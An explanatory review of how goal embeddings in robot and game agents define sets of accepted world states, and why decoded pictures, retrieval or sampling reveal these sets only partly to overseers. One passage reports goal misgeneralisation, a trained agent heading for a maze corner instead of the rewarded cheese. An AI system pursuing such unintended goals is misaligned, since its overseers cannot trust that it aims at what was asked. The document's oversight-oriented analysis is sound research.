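# Recovering which world states a goal embedding picks out

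## Goal embeddings and the states they accept

A goal embedding is a list of numbers that specifies what an artificial agent should bring about. A neural network turns each reading from the agent's camera or other sensor into a list of the same length, a formula measures how well that list matches the goal embedding, and the agent acts to improve the match. Such agents move real robot arms and steer simulated robots through mazes. Reading a goal embedding directly does little to show what the agent is trying to bring about, because the numbers have no labels and there are many of them, 192 in one recent system and about 360,000 in another.

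In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, a single policy (the function that picks the agent's actions) takes the goal as an extra input and learns to reach many different goals. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) traces the idea to papers by Kaelbling in 1993 and Schaul and colleagues in 2015. In earlier work, the goal could be easy to read. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues trained a simulated arm to push a box to a target, and the goal was the target's three coordinates. They treated each goal as a yes-or-no condition on the state of the world and counted any state that met it as success. In the box task, this meant any state with the box within a fixed tolerance of the target, wherever the arm was.

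A robot that works from camera images has no box coordinates to compare. Comparing pixels is unreliable because, as Nair, Pong and colleagues pointed out in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018), images of similar object arrangements can differ enormously pixel by pixel. They instead used an encoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector. They encoded the goal photograph and each new camera image, and rewarded the agent for bringing the camera image's vector close to the goal's. The method worked on a real robot, but it turned the goal into a vector that people can't easily interpret.

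### Acting toward a vector

The more recent *V-JEPA 2* (2025) uses a goal embedding to control a robot arm. The encoder E turns a camera frame o into a grid of 16 × 16 × 1,408 numbers, E(o). It also turns a photograph of the finished task, supplied by a person, into the goal embedding, g. A second network, the world model, has learned from under 62 hours of robot video how the numbers change when the arm moves. To choose a movement, the planner draws 800 candidates at random, uses the world model to predict the numbers each would produce, and measures each prediction's distance from g by adding up the absolute differences. It narrows the search around the best candidates, repeats this ten times, carries out one movement, takes a new picture and starts again. Each movement takes 16 seconds to compute. In two laboratories absent from the robot training data, the arm picked up a cup and put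 it in the right place in 80% of trials, but it needed two extra photographs of intermediate stages to do this.

The goal score is the number that this search maximizes. Here it is the negative of the summed differences, but elsewhere it is the negative squared distance, −‖E(o) − g‖², or the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The choice may matter less than expected. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), planning worked over the same range with either cosine or squared distance for four of the five encoders.

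None of these formulas was trained. According to *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), engineers write the distance by hand after training in every deployed world model of this family, and it gives no special weight to the parts of the vector that matter for the task. Hu, He and colleagues replaced it with a score taken from the world model's own training objective, and a real robot arm went from 60 successes in 100 trials to 85. But this score rates a sequence of actions from a given starting point rather than a situation by itself, so it does not mark out a set of situations the way a plain distance does.

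The goal can also be given as a sentence instead of a photograph. One method embeds the instruction and the camera image with a model trained on both text and pictures, and uses the similarity of the two vectors as the score. In *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network to predict target vectors in the world model's own space from an instruction and the current camera image. Their agent recomputes the targets at every planning step, so the goal embedding g for an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" changes with the scene.

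A predicted g also need not be the embedding of any real observation. *GORDON* (2026) uses the average of the embeddings of the final frames of several demonstrations as the goal, and this average may not match any real observation either. When it doesn't, no state of the world scores a perfect match, and which states the goal accepts depends on how close a match has to be to count.

### The accepted set

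Write s for a world state, meaning the full situation, including whatever no sensor registers. Write o(s) for the observation that the sensors deliver in that state. The accepted set of a goal embedding g at a threshold t is then

A(g, t) = {s : score(E(o(s)), g) ≥ t},

that is, every world state whose observation, once encoded, scores at least t against the goal.

Suppose a robot stands on one of 100 floor squares in a storeroom, a box lies on one of 10 shelves, and a door outside the camera's view is open or shut. That makes 100 × 10 × 2 = 2,000 world states, but only 1,000 distinct images, because the door never appears in the image. Suppose also that the encoder outputs only the shelf number, so the 1,000 images map to 10 embeddings. If the robot's goal is given as a photograph of the box on shelf 3, then g = 3. All 200 states with the box on shelf 3 have a squared distance of zero and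 the best possible score, regardless of where the robot stands or whether the door is open. Any one picture of the goal, including the original photograph, matches only 2 of those states, one with the door open and one with it shut.

Information is lost twice, once between the world and the image and once between the image and the vector. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies networks that block a robot's dangerous actions, and uses the word "fiber" for the set of all world states that have the same embedding. Any function of the embedding has the same value for every state on a fiber. A better encoder can separate those states if they look different on camera, but not if they produce the same image. This argument doesn't depend on anything specific to safety filters, so it also applies to a goal score. In the storeroom,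 a new encoder could recover the robot's square, but recovering the door would require a new camera.

Information loss at the camera is easy to produce on real hardware. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) gave a robot arm a pan of wax on a hotplate and a safety controller that should lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With both an infrared and an ordinary camera, the controller lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. With the ordinary camera alone, it failed 85% of the time. They call such missing quantities "unknown unknowns", because a model that learns its own description of the world from images may not represent temperature at all. The robot was avoiding a condition and had no goal photograph, but a goal given as an ordinary photograph of the pan would also leave out the temperature. The same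 problem occurs outside robotics. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) collects pairs of identical computer screens with different hidden states, where the same action leads to different results.

Some encoders take in a history of observations, which reduces the information lost at the camera. A robot that shut the door a minute ago can then remember that it did. But a goal made from a single photograph has no history, so it leaves out the door even when the agent can keep track of it.

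Encoders often discard information by design. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) requires a good goal embedding to keep enough information to act optimally and to discard whatever is irrelevant to reaching the goal, such as background noise. The encoder in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) never has to reconstruct its input, so it retains only what affects the next state. Users usually want this. Someone who photographs a box on shelf 3 probably does not care which square the robot was on, and a goal that accepted only that square would be worse. A large accepted set is therefore not a defect in itself, but the encoder should discard the same things the user would. It learns what to discard from prediction errors or travel times, with no information about what the user cares about. The proof by Park and colleagues that their embedding drops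 only noise also assumes that each observation determines the underlying state, which is not true in the storeroom example because of the door.

### Choosing a threshold

The definition of A(g, t) includes a threshold t, which many agents do not have. The planner in *V-JEPA 2* searches for the highest available score and does not check whether that score is high enough to count as reaching the goal. When the arm is given three goal photographs in sequence, it switches between them on a fixed schedule, working on the first for 4 time steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4.

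It is safer to think of a goal embedding as having nested accepted sets. Lowering t can only add states. In the storeroom, t = 0 gives the 200 states with the box on shelf 3. Lowering t to −1 adds the states with the box on neighbouring shelves 2 and 4, for a total of 600, and lowering it to −4 brings the total to 1,000. The larger sets are useful only when an agent finds shelf 3 blocked, because they include its second choices, shelves 2 and 4.

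A real image encoder gives practically every recorded image its own vector, as Mootz and colleagues note of their data, so requiring a perfect match shrinks the set to little more than the photographed scene. The threshold therefore has to allow some tolerance. *AnySafe* (2025), which concerns situations a robot must avoid, calibrates a threshold on similarity between embeddings, and this determines the size of the forbidden set. A slightly loose threshold can admit states far from the goal, because distance between embeddings often stops growing as states get farther apart. In a simulated two-room environment, *LiND-JEPA* (2026) compares distance to the goal across the floor with distance to the goal embedding, and for three existing encoders the embedding distance levels off as the floor distance increases. Once t is low enough to reach that plateau, states at very different distances from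 the goal enter the set almost together.

### Three senses of "accept"

So far, saying that a goal embedding "accepts" a state has meant that the state's score is high. "Accepts" could also have two other meanings, and these can pick out quite different states.

One reading is that the agent earned a high reward in such states during training. For Nair and colleagues, these are the states whose embeddings are close to the goal's, since their reward is the negative distance between embeddings. *GoalLadder* (2025) uses the same reward. In Park and colleagues' basic setting, the reward depends on whether the state exactly matches the goal state, but the policy receives only the goal's embedding. In the storeroom, that reward would favour 1 state in 2,000, while the policy would receive an embedding shared by 200. A learned distance can also differ from a person's idea of success. In *GORDON*,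 several states can be close to the goal embedding and still fail the real success condition. This reading does not apply to the arm in *V-JEPA 2*, because its planner had no reward in training.

On the other reading, a goal embedding accepts the states that the trained agent actually goes to and stays in. The agent may be unable to reach high-scoring states. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that the V-JEPA 2 planner succeeded in 0% of trials when it had to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, given only a photograph of the final state. Picking something up takes the arm further from the goal before it gets closer, and the planner did not choose such moves. A two-level planner that proposed its own intermediate targets, and used the same kind of distance as its score, placed a cup correctly in 70% of trials. The better planner changed where the arm ended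 up without changing the goal score. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found that in 26 of 37 failed runs of LeWorldModel, another planner of this type, the agent finished farther from its goal than it had started.

Agents can also competently go to states that nobody rewarded as such, which is called goal misgeneralisation. In one of the tasks in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a simulated mouse trained to find cheese went to the corner of the maze instead, although the corner itself had never carried a reward. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict such outcomes from over 100 training pipelines, with each agent tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. The mouse had no goal embedding to inspect, so its case is evidence of a gap between reward and behaviour, but not of how often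 a goal embedding and behaviour diverge.

### Four readouts

A readout is any method that turns a goal embedding g into something a person can look at or read. The four main kinds all use the score to find or make something that fits g. They don't show whether the agent would go there.

Decoding uses another network, the decoder, which has learned to turn vectors back into images. Director, the agent in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022), includes one. In the storeroom, a decoder would output an image of the box on shelf 3. Because g does not contain the robot's square, the decoder would have to put the robot on some square or blur it over several.

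Retrieval computes the goal score of every observation in a stored collection and displays the highest-scoring ones, so it needs no new network. If the collection contains only pictures of the robot near the door, every result will show it there.

A description of the embedding in words, such as "box on shelf 3", can leave the robot's position unspecified, which a single sharp picture cannot do. But it can also omit something the embedding contains.

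Optimization starts from an arbitrary image, often random noise, and adjusts the pixels until the encoder's output matches g. The resulting image scores well because it was optimized to do so, but it may not look like anything a camera would record.

### Why the rest of the set matters

Suppose that an open door lets visitors wander into the area where the robot moves. The door is open in 100 of the 200 states that the goal accepts. These states score the same as the other 100, so the goal gives the robot no reason to prefer a shut door. If the shortest way to the box leads through that door, the robot may well leave it open. An overseer who decodes the goal gets an accurate picture of a box on shelf 3, but the door is outside the camera's view, so more pictures from the same camera wouldn't show it. Other hazards are visible but easy to miss. Suppose the robot blocks a fire exit when it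 stands on square 88. Only 1 in every 100 images that fit the goal shows it there.

The overseer cares about what the robot will do, and that depends partly on where it stops. A robot that always stops in front of the shelf will never visit most of the 200 states. But its starting point, its planner and the obstacles in its way all affect where it stops, and they can change while the encoder and the goal stay the same. An assurance that holds through those changes has to cover every state the goal accepts. Mootz and colleagues recount that work on safety certificates for learned embeddings already imposes a similar standard, under which an embedding counts as safe only if every world state that maps to it is safe. The picture of the box on shelf 3 fails that standard even if only the 2 states it depicts are counted, because the door is open in one of them.

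## What mathematics says about inferring a set from a few examples

Hold the goal embedding g fixed, and the goal score becomes an ordinary function. It takes an observation x, such as a camera image, and returns a number:

f(x) = score(E(x), g).

A readout gives a person a few inputs where f is high, and the person guesses where else f is high. General theorems about functions limit how good such guesses can be, and these theorems also apply to goal scores.

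### The best input and the worst input

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) studied feature visualization, in which a program optimizes an image to make one unit of a network respond as strongly as possible. They asked how well such images let a person predict f, the unit's response, for other images. Their proofs don't depend on f coming from a unit, so they also apply when f is a goal score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

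The set-up is generous to the person. An input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, such as pixel brightnesses. The person learns the worst input, the best input and the score of each:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max).

A readout of a goal embedding usually gives only an approximation to x_max. The person then uses a rule D to turn these four items into a predicted score for every input. D can be any rule, including human judgement. The error of D, ‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞, is the largest gap between the predicted and true scores at any input.

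Proposition 1 sets a baseline. If the person predicts the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2, for every input, the error is at most half the range:

‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞ ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2.

This prediction makes no use of the two images. By Theorem 1, no rule that does use them has a better guarantee. For every rule D and every function f, there is another function f′ with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖∞ ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2.

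The proof needs only two functions on a line. Put the worst input at 0, with score 0, and the best at 1, with score 1. One function stays at 0 until the halfway point and then climbs in a straight line to 1. The other climbs to 1 by the halfway point and stays there. The person has the same four items in both cases, so D gives the same prediction for both. But at the halfway point the true scores are 0 and 1, and any single prediction is at least one half away from one of them. (The flat stretches create ties for best and worst input. Tilting them slightly breaks the ties and leaves the gap as close to 1 as one likes.)

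Theorem 2 is closer to the question of which states a goal accepts. It asks only whether f(x) lies above the midpoint m, which amounts to asking whether x is in the accepted set at a threshold of m. Write 1[·] for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Unless f is constant, every rule D again has an f′ with the same best and worst inputs and the same two scores, such that

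‖1[f′ > m] − 1[D(Φ(f′)) > m]‖∞ = 1.

The rule puts at least one input, and possibly far more, on the wrong side of the threshold. For example, suppose the storeroom has ten states, one for each shelf the box could be on. Two possible goal scores both give shelf 3 a score of 1 and shelf 10 a score of 0, but the first gives the other eight shelves 0.1 and the second gives them 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5, the first score accepts 1 state and the second accepts 9.

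An overseer who has the best picture, the worst picture and both numbers can't tell which score the robot has. Predicting 0.5 for the other eight shelves is off by 0.4 in either case, while predicting 0.9 is right for the second score and off by 0.8 for the first. At this threshold, 2⁸ = 256 accepted sets fit the evidence. Scoring each additional shelf halves that number, so the overseer has to score all eight to narrow it to one.

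### What a person would have to know in advance

Background knowledge about f might rule out the troublesome alternatives. Geirhos and colleagues examined a series of assumptions, most of them stronger than anything an overseer is likely to know about an image encoder.

| What the person already knows about f | Can they predict f(x) to within a chosen error? | Can they tell whether f(x) is nearer the top or the bottom? |
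|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| A neural network computes it | No | No |
| A network trained to minimize average error computes it | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
| It is linear, with two or more input numbers | No | No |
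| It is linear, with one input number | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A "No" here means that, with a few exceptions such as constant functions, every function in the class shares its best and worst inputs with another function in the class that the person's rule gets wrong. For convex functions, the unavoidable error is a quarter of the range instead of half.

Linear functions have more exceptions, because some positions of the best and worst inputs do identify the function. But the function can be ambiguous even with only two pixels. Suppose the best image has a white first pixel and a black second pixel, and the worst image has the reverse. The score could be the brightness of the first pixel or the darkness of the second, because the two images differ in both pixels. If both pixels are white, the first score is 1 and the second is 0.

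The exception for slowly changing functions is narrow. Let L be the most that f can change per unit of distance between inputs, where the distance between two images is the largest difference in any one pixel. For f to reach both f_min and f_max, L must be at least (f_max − f_min) divided by the distance between the worst and best inputs. By Theorems 4 and 5, the person is back to guessing the midpoint once L is twice that minimum, so the exception covers only functions with a smaller L.

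A known L is still useful close to an example. If an image scores f_max, every image within distance (f_max − t)/L of it scores at least t. With f_max = 1, t = 0.5 and L = 50, this guarantee covers every image in which no pixel differs from the example by more than 1% of full brightness. Moving a dark box along a white shelf changes some pixels by much more, so the guarantee covers little beyond near-copies of the example.

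Knowing that goal scores are negative distances from g does little by itself to make them easier to predict, because this form rules out almost nothing. If f is any function whose highest value is 0, and the encoder outputs the single number E(x) = g − f(x), then −|E(x) − g| = f(x), so f is a negative distance from a goal. To narrow down the possibilities, the overseer needs to know something about the particular encoder.

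More examples don't remove the problem either. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their results extend to the five or ten best-scoring images in a dataset, since two simple functions can share all their peaks and still differ close to them. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) proved a related result about explanations of single decisions in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They call an explanation informative if it limits how the function could behave on a random sample of other inputs more than the decision alone does. One kind they studied is an input that gets the opposite decision, such as a loan application that the system would have approved. If the recipient knows only that the function is continuous, any finite number of these explanations is uninformative, because a continuous function can pass through all the reported points and do anything elsewhere.

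The same kind of explanation becomes informative if it comes with a guarantee that no closer input gets the opposite decision, because the decision is then known for every closer input. For a goal embedding, the equivalent would be the nearest observation that the goal rejects, since every observation closer to the example would be in the accepted set. But Günther and colleagues point out that practical methods search heuristically for a nearby input and can't guarantee that it is the nearest. Finding the nearest one exactly is a hard computation for a large network.

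Their theorems concern tables of data rather than images, and an explanation counts only if it excludes some behaviour with certainty. They leave conclusions that hold with high probability to future work, though random sampling already supports such conclusions.

### Drawing examples at random

Suppose that an unknown share p of the accepted set is not what the user intended. If somebody draws n examples from the set independently and at random, the chance that all of them look as intended is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the unintended share after n clean draws:

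p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After five clean draws, the upper limit on the unintended share is 45% at 95% confidence. It falls to 14% after 20 clean draws and 1% after 300. For large n, the limit is close to 3/n. The calculation assumes nothing about f, so it holds however irregular f is.

In the storeroom, the robot blocks the fire exit in 1 of every 100 images that fit the goal. Twenty random draws would miss all of these images 82% of the time, and 300 would miss them 5% of the time. Sampling helps little with much rarer cases. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that when a probability is far below 1/n, a sample of size n almost always contains no instance, so it can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) notes that the number of draws needed to see an event once grows as one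 over its probability.

None of the four readouts draws at random from the accepted set by default. A standard decoder returns the same image each time for a given g, retrieval favours the top of the set, and optimization follows the slope from its starting image. A description in words isn't a draw at all. So the 14% limit does not apply to twenty pictures from a readout, though they may look varied.

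The simplest way to sample accepted observations properly is to draw from a chosen distribution over observations, score each draw and keep those that reach the threshold. In the storeroom, the goal accepts one image in ten, so collecting 300 accepted images takes about 3,000 draws. If it accepted one in a million, collecting the same number would take about 300 million draws.

A method called adaptive multilevel splitting takes less computation because it uses the nesting of accepted sets. It starts with a population of random inputs and a low threshold, discards the inputs scoring below it, copies the survivors, and randomly changes the copies while keeping their scores above the threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats. Six steps that each keep a tenth of the population reach a set that holds one input in a million. The copies must change enough that they don't resemble one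 another, or they can't be treated as independent draws.

Any share of accepted images also depends on the distribution the images are drawn from. If the robot is equally likely to be on any square, it blocks the fire exit in 1% of accepted images. If the distribution reflects a robot that tends to park near that exit, the figure is higher. If each pixel is drawn independently at random, almost every image is noise.

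Sampling can support a description as well as a set of pictures. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, considered the common practice of labelling a neuron with whichever concept on a list best matches its activity on a set of test images. Their analysis also covers directions in a network's internal space, so it fits a goal score based on similarity to g. Suppose the overseer turns the score into a yes or no with a threshold and measures how often the answer agrees with each of C yes-or-no descriptions on n independent random images. With probability at least 1 − δ, every measured agreement is within

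√(ln(2C/δ) / 2n)

of its true value. For 1,000 descriptions, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, this is 2.3 percentage points.

This guarantee holds only for average agreement. A description that matches the goal on 99.9% of images can still be wrong about every image of a blocked exit, if such images are one in a thousand. Some measures are also less precise for rare concepts. One measure Yan and colleagues use is how well the score ranks images that contain a concept above those that don't. Its margin of error is about 16 times as wide for a concept found in one image in 1,000 as for one found in half of them. The procedure also can't select a description that is missing from the list.

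### Why a small share can matter

An overseer who ignores 1% of an accepted set may miss dangerous states. Wu and Hilton give two reasons to care about behaviour too rare to appear in training. A system in use may process far more inputs than it did in training, and conditions may change so that the rare inputs become common. Both reasons apply to goals. For example, if a robot ended each task in a random accepted state and 0.1% of those states were dangerous, it would reach a dangerous one about ten times in 10,000 tasks.

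A real robot doesn't choose its final state at random, so the share can badly misrepresent the risk. If somebody left a pallet in front of the shelf, the nearest free place to stand might be square 88, where the robot blocks the fire exit. The robot would still block the exit in only 1% of accepted images, but it could do so on every trip.

### Testing a state and finding one

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems describe the worst case. For every function that a person predicts correctly, there is another with the same best and worst inputs that the person would get wrong. How often training produces the second kind is an open problem, though they note that their counterexamples are simple functions, which ordinary training could well produce. In experiments, people shown images of a unit's best and worst inputs predict its response better than chance. This is compatible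 with the theorems, because their guesses may happen to suit those networks. But there is currently no way to know beforehand whether a person's guesses suit a particular encoder.

An inspector who has a copy of the encoder can test any state they are worried about instead of guessing. They take or render a picture of the state, encode it and compute its score against g. In the storeroom, a picture of the box on shelf 3 and the robot on square 88 gets the best possible score, so the goal accepts that state. The inspector doesn't need to test the door, because it never appears in the image.

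Testing a named state takes one run of the encoder, however rare the state is. Thinking of the right state to test is harder. A list of 20 yes-or-no features of a scene describes about a million combinations, and the feature that matters may not be on the list. Wu and Hilton's example of SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any file into a 256-bit code, shows the difference between testing and finding. It is easy to check whether a given file produces a given code, and to estimate the share of files that produce it, because the codes behave as if they were random. But finding even one such file is computationally infeasible.

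Random sampling doesn't require the inspector to name possible problems in advance. Someone who never thought of fire exits may notice one behind the robot in the 150th picture. But it takes many draws, and the problem has to be visible in the picture.

Some methods fall between naming a state and drawing blindly: they search for a kind of failure the inspector has defined. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) tests whether a system stays safe from a whole set of starting states. Its method learns where failures are likely, samples those regions more heavily, and corrects for the extra sampling when estimating the overall failure rate. A similar method could estimate the share of accepted states in which the robot blocks an exit. But it needs a test that classifies each state as a failure or not, so someone must already have decided what counts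 as a failure.

Even with such a test, very rare failures are difficult to measure. Wu and Hilton estimated how often random text would make a particular token (a word or part of one) the top prediction of small language models with one to four layers. They used about 4 billion runs per model and type of text to get the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but gave the estimation methods only 65,536 runs. The most accurate methods searched for inputs that produced the token and then corrected for having searched. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found on the same benchmark that for the rarest tokens these methods often failed to find such an input and estimated zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. An inspector would not have those probabilities,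 and could easily mistake a zero from a failed search for evidence of safety.

Parulekar and Liu applied multilevel splitting to the model's internal activations instead of its input text. The best earlier method that works on activations tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Their estimates were less biased, though some were far too low. The method draws activations from a fitted statistical distribution rather than from actual text, so it gives a probability but no example of a text that causes the event. For a goal embedding, an inspector could use such an estimate as a warning that the accepted set contains a defined hazard, but would not get a picture of it.

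A probability can even be estimated from the network's weights alone. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts from a known distribution of inputs and approximates how each layer transforms it. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this method was in some cases over 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. But these networks had random weights and took random numbers as inputs. A trained image encoder is much harder to handle, and nobody can write down a formula for the distribution of real camera images.

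The definition of failure can be broad, though. Wu and Hilton suggest that "the model writes buggy code" could become a formal test if a second language model checks the code for bugs. Similarly, an inspector could use an image-reading model to check each accepted picture against the user's instructions and flag anything odd. It might flag a blocked fire exit that nobody had listed, but not the open door.

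## Working agents whose goals are decoded into pictures

Several research agents can turn their goal embeddings into pictures, which their designers look at to see what the agent is aiming for. The decoder network that draws the pictures receives only the goal embedding g, not the formula for the goal score or the threshold, so two agents can have the same decoded picture but accept different states.

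### One autoencoder for goals, rewards and pictures

Nair and colleagues built an early example, RIG, in 2018. It uses a variational autoencoder, an encoder and a decoder trained together. The encoder turns a camera image into a mean and a spread for each number in a short vector, and RIG uses the means as the embedding. Training favours accurate reconstructions and pulls the vectors towards a standard bell curve around zero.

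Because the vectors follow a roughly known distribution, RIG can generate its own practice goals by drawing random vectors and using each as g. These goals have no photograph, but the decoder can produce an image of each one. After practice, a person supplies a real photograph of the goal. The reward throughout is −‖E(o) − g‖. On a real robot arm, RIG pushed a puck to within 4.5 cm of its target on average, versus 14.9 cm for a method that compared pixels.

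Nair and colleagues also tried other rewards on a simulated pushing task. One gave more weight to the numbers where the encoder's spread was small. Another decoded g and compared the picture with the camera image pixel by pixel. The agent did much better with the plain distance than with the weighted one, and it learned faster with the plain distance than with the pixel comparison.

Such a choice can change the accepted set without changing the decoded picture of g. Suppose g = (0, 0) and two states have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 2). Their Euclidean distances from g are 1 and 2, so a limit of 1.5 accepts only the first. If squared differences in the first number count nine times as much, the distances become 3 and 2, and a limit of 2.5 accepts only the second.

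### One photograph, two accepted sets

*Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of scoring the same goal photographs. Its agent, LEXA, starts without a task. One policy explores a simulated environment, looking for situations where its predictions are uncertain, while another practises reaching the images found during exploration. A person then gives the second policy a goal photograph.

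The first score is the cosine of the angle between the world model's current state and the state it infers from the photograph. The second uses a network that estimates how many steps separate two embeddings, and the reward is the negative of that estimate. The network learns from pairs of moments in the world model's imagined runs. Pairs from different runs get the maximum distance as their training target.

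Mendonca and colleagues explain that the cosine depends on how well the whole image matches. The robot's own position is easy to match and counts for a lot, so the resulting policies tend to neglect objects. The time-based distance gives more weight to objects and little to the robot's position, because the robot can change its position in a few steps.

In the storeroom, suppose the robot can reach any square within 18 steps, but moving the box to a different shelf takes at least 40. If the goal is a photograph of the box on shelf 3, then under an accurate time-based distance with a limit of 20 steps, only states with the box on that shelf count as reaching the goal, wherever the robot is. Cosine similarity between embeddings of the whole image might instead give a higher score to the box on shelf 4 with the robot in its photographed position than to the box on shelf 3 with the robot across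 the room, because the robot takes up more of the image than the box does.

LEXA's success rates fit this explanation:

| Goals | Cosine | Time-based distance |
|---|---|---|
| Body poses of a two-legged walker | 73.1% | 36.7% |
| Body poses of a four-legged robot | 56.1% | 31.4% |
| Reaching for and moving blocks between bins | 45.8% | 69.4% |
| Operating objects in a kitchen | 6.0% | 37.5% |

The cosine reward did better when the goal was a body pose, and the time-based distance did better when objects had to move. These rates are only indirect evidence about the accepted sets, because one reward may also be easier to learn from than the other.

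The score can come from a separate stage of training. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) uses no goal distance when training its world model. In such a design, engineers could change the accepted set by replacing the learned goal cost, without changing g or its decoded picture.

### How Director sets a goal

People choose the final goals for RIG and LEXA. Director, the 2022 agent by Hafner and colleagues, sets its own intermediate goals, so no photograph shows what those goals are. Its world model compresses the history of observations and actions into a state s of 1,024 numbers. The world model is trained partly to reconstruct the current image from s, so Director has an image decoder from the start.

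A policy called the manager sets a goal, and another policy, the worker, moves the body to reach it. The goal g is also a vector of 1,024 numbers. Having the manager choose all of these numbers directly worked in some environments but failed where rewards were rare. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained a second autoencoder to compress states into an 8 × 8 grid with exactly one cell switched on in each row. Every 8 time steps, the manager chooses a grid and the second autoencoder expands it into g.

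The manager earns the task's reward plus a small bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. In the standard version, the worker's reward depends only on how well the current state matches g.

The grid allows 8⁸ = 16,777,216 goals. After training stops, a person could in principle decode every goal the manager can set, though each picture would still show only g.

### What the worker's reward accepts

Hafner and colleagues call the worker's reward max-cosine. Write ‖v‖ for the length of a vector v. Then

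r = (g/m) · (s/m), where m = max(‖g‖, ‖s‖).

If θ is the angle between g and s, this equals

r = cos θ × (shorter length / longer length).

The reward is 1 only if the state vector s equals the goal vector g. If s is as long as g but 25.8° away from it, the reward is cos 25.8° = 0.9. If s points in the same direction as g but is twice or half as long, the reward is 0.5, whereas an ordinary cosine would give 1. Hafner and colleagues included length because an ordinary cosine encourages the worker to stay near the zero vector, where a small movement is enough to make s point in any direction.

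The decoder draws only g, but at a threshold of 0.9 the worker's goal accepts every state vector of g's length within 25.8° of g. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, these vectors can differ from g in 1,023 independent directions. Most of them probably don't correspond to any state the world can produce, but the goal accepts those that do.

The reward can also make some of the numbers optional. Suppose g = (1, 0). The states (0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) both earn 0.8, so the second number makes no difference until s is longer than g. The state (1, 1), for example, earns only 0.5. A negative distance would always penalize a non-zero second number. In Hafner and colleagues' tests, negative distance did substantially worse than three rewards based on products like the one above. They suspect the products helped because a zero in the goal can make that part of the state optional. The decoded picture doesn't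 show which parts are optional, since the decoder has to fill every pixel.

### What Director's pictures showed

In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to find an object in a maze using its camera and body sensors. The decoded goals showed a purple wall in the middle of the maze, then the object, then a brown wall behind the object. Aiming for the brown wall took the robot onto the object, where it earned its reward. Nobody had programmed this sequence, and the pictures make it easy to follow.

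In Crafter, a survival game, the decoded goals showed more wood, stone and tools in the inventory at the bottom of the screen. At nightfall they showed small caves and islands where the player could hide from monsters. Hafner and colleagues judged that the manager generally specified the surrounding terrain less closely. But every picture includes some terrain, and a viewer can't tell from one picture whether it is part of the goal. In Pong, the decoded goals showed a higher score, but a Pong screen also shows a ball and two paddles, which may or may not be part of the goal.

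In a task where the agent had to collect certain objects, the worker reached them whatever wall textures the goal picture showed. Hafner and colleagues take this as a sign that the worker had learned to focus on the parts of a goal it could achieve. The picture was therefore not a reliable forecast of how the walls would look.

A picture can also leave out something that g contains. For a simulated walker, the decoded goals showed a body leaning forward with both feet off the ground. A still image can't show speed, but Director's state can include it, and Hafner and colleagues think the manager's goals probably also included high forward speed. If so, a walker frozen in the pictured pose would match the picture but might score badly. The storeroom door, by contrast, is missing from both the embedding and the picture.

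*H-JEPA* (2026) trains small networks, called probes, to estimate quantities such as a cube's position or the speeds of a robot arm's joints from embeddings. A similar probe might estimate the speed encoded in a Director goal. It would not show how much speed affects the reward, because an embedding can contain information that hardly changes the reward.

### Checking a prompt before training

*GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) uses pictures to check a goal before the agent learns to pursue it. The user supplies a short video or a sentence, such as "spider running fast" for a four-legged robot. An existing video-and-language model turns this prompt into a vector. If the prompt is a sentence, another network moves the vector closer to the one a matching video would have. A third network, the connector, converts the vector into a sequence of target states in the world model's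 own space.

The world model's decoder can turn these targets into a short clip. If the clip shows the wrong movement, the user can reword the prompt before training a policy, which takes up to five hours per prompt. Mazzaglia and colleagues point out that users of earlier methods often had to train the agent to find out what a prompt rewarded.

A clip also shows movement better than a single picture. Each GenRL state describes only one image, so any movement in the goal has to appear as a change from one target to the next.

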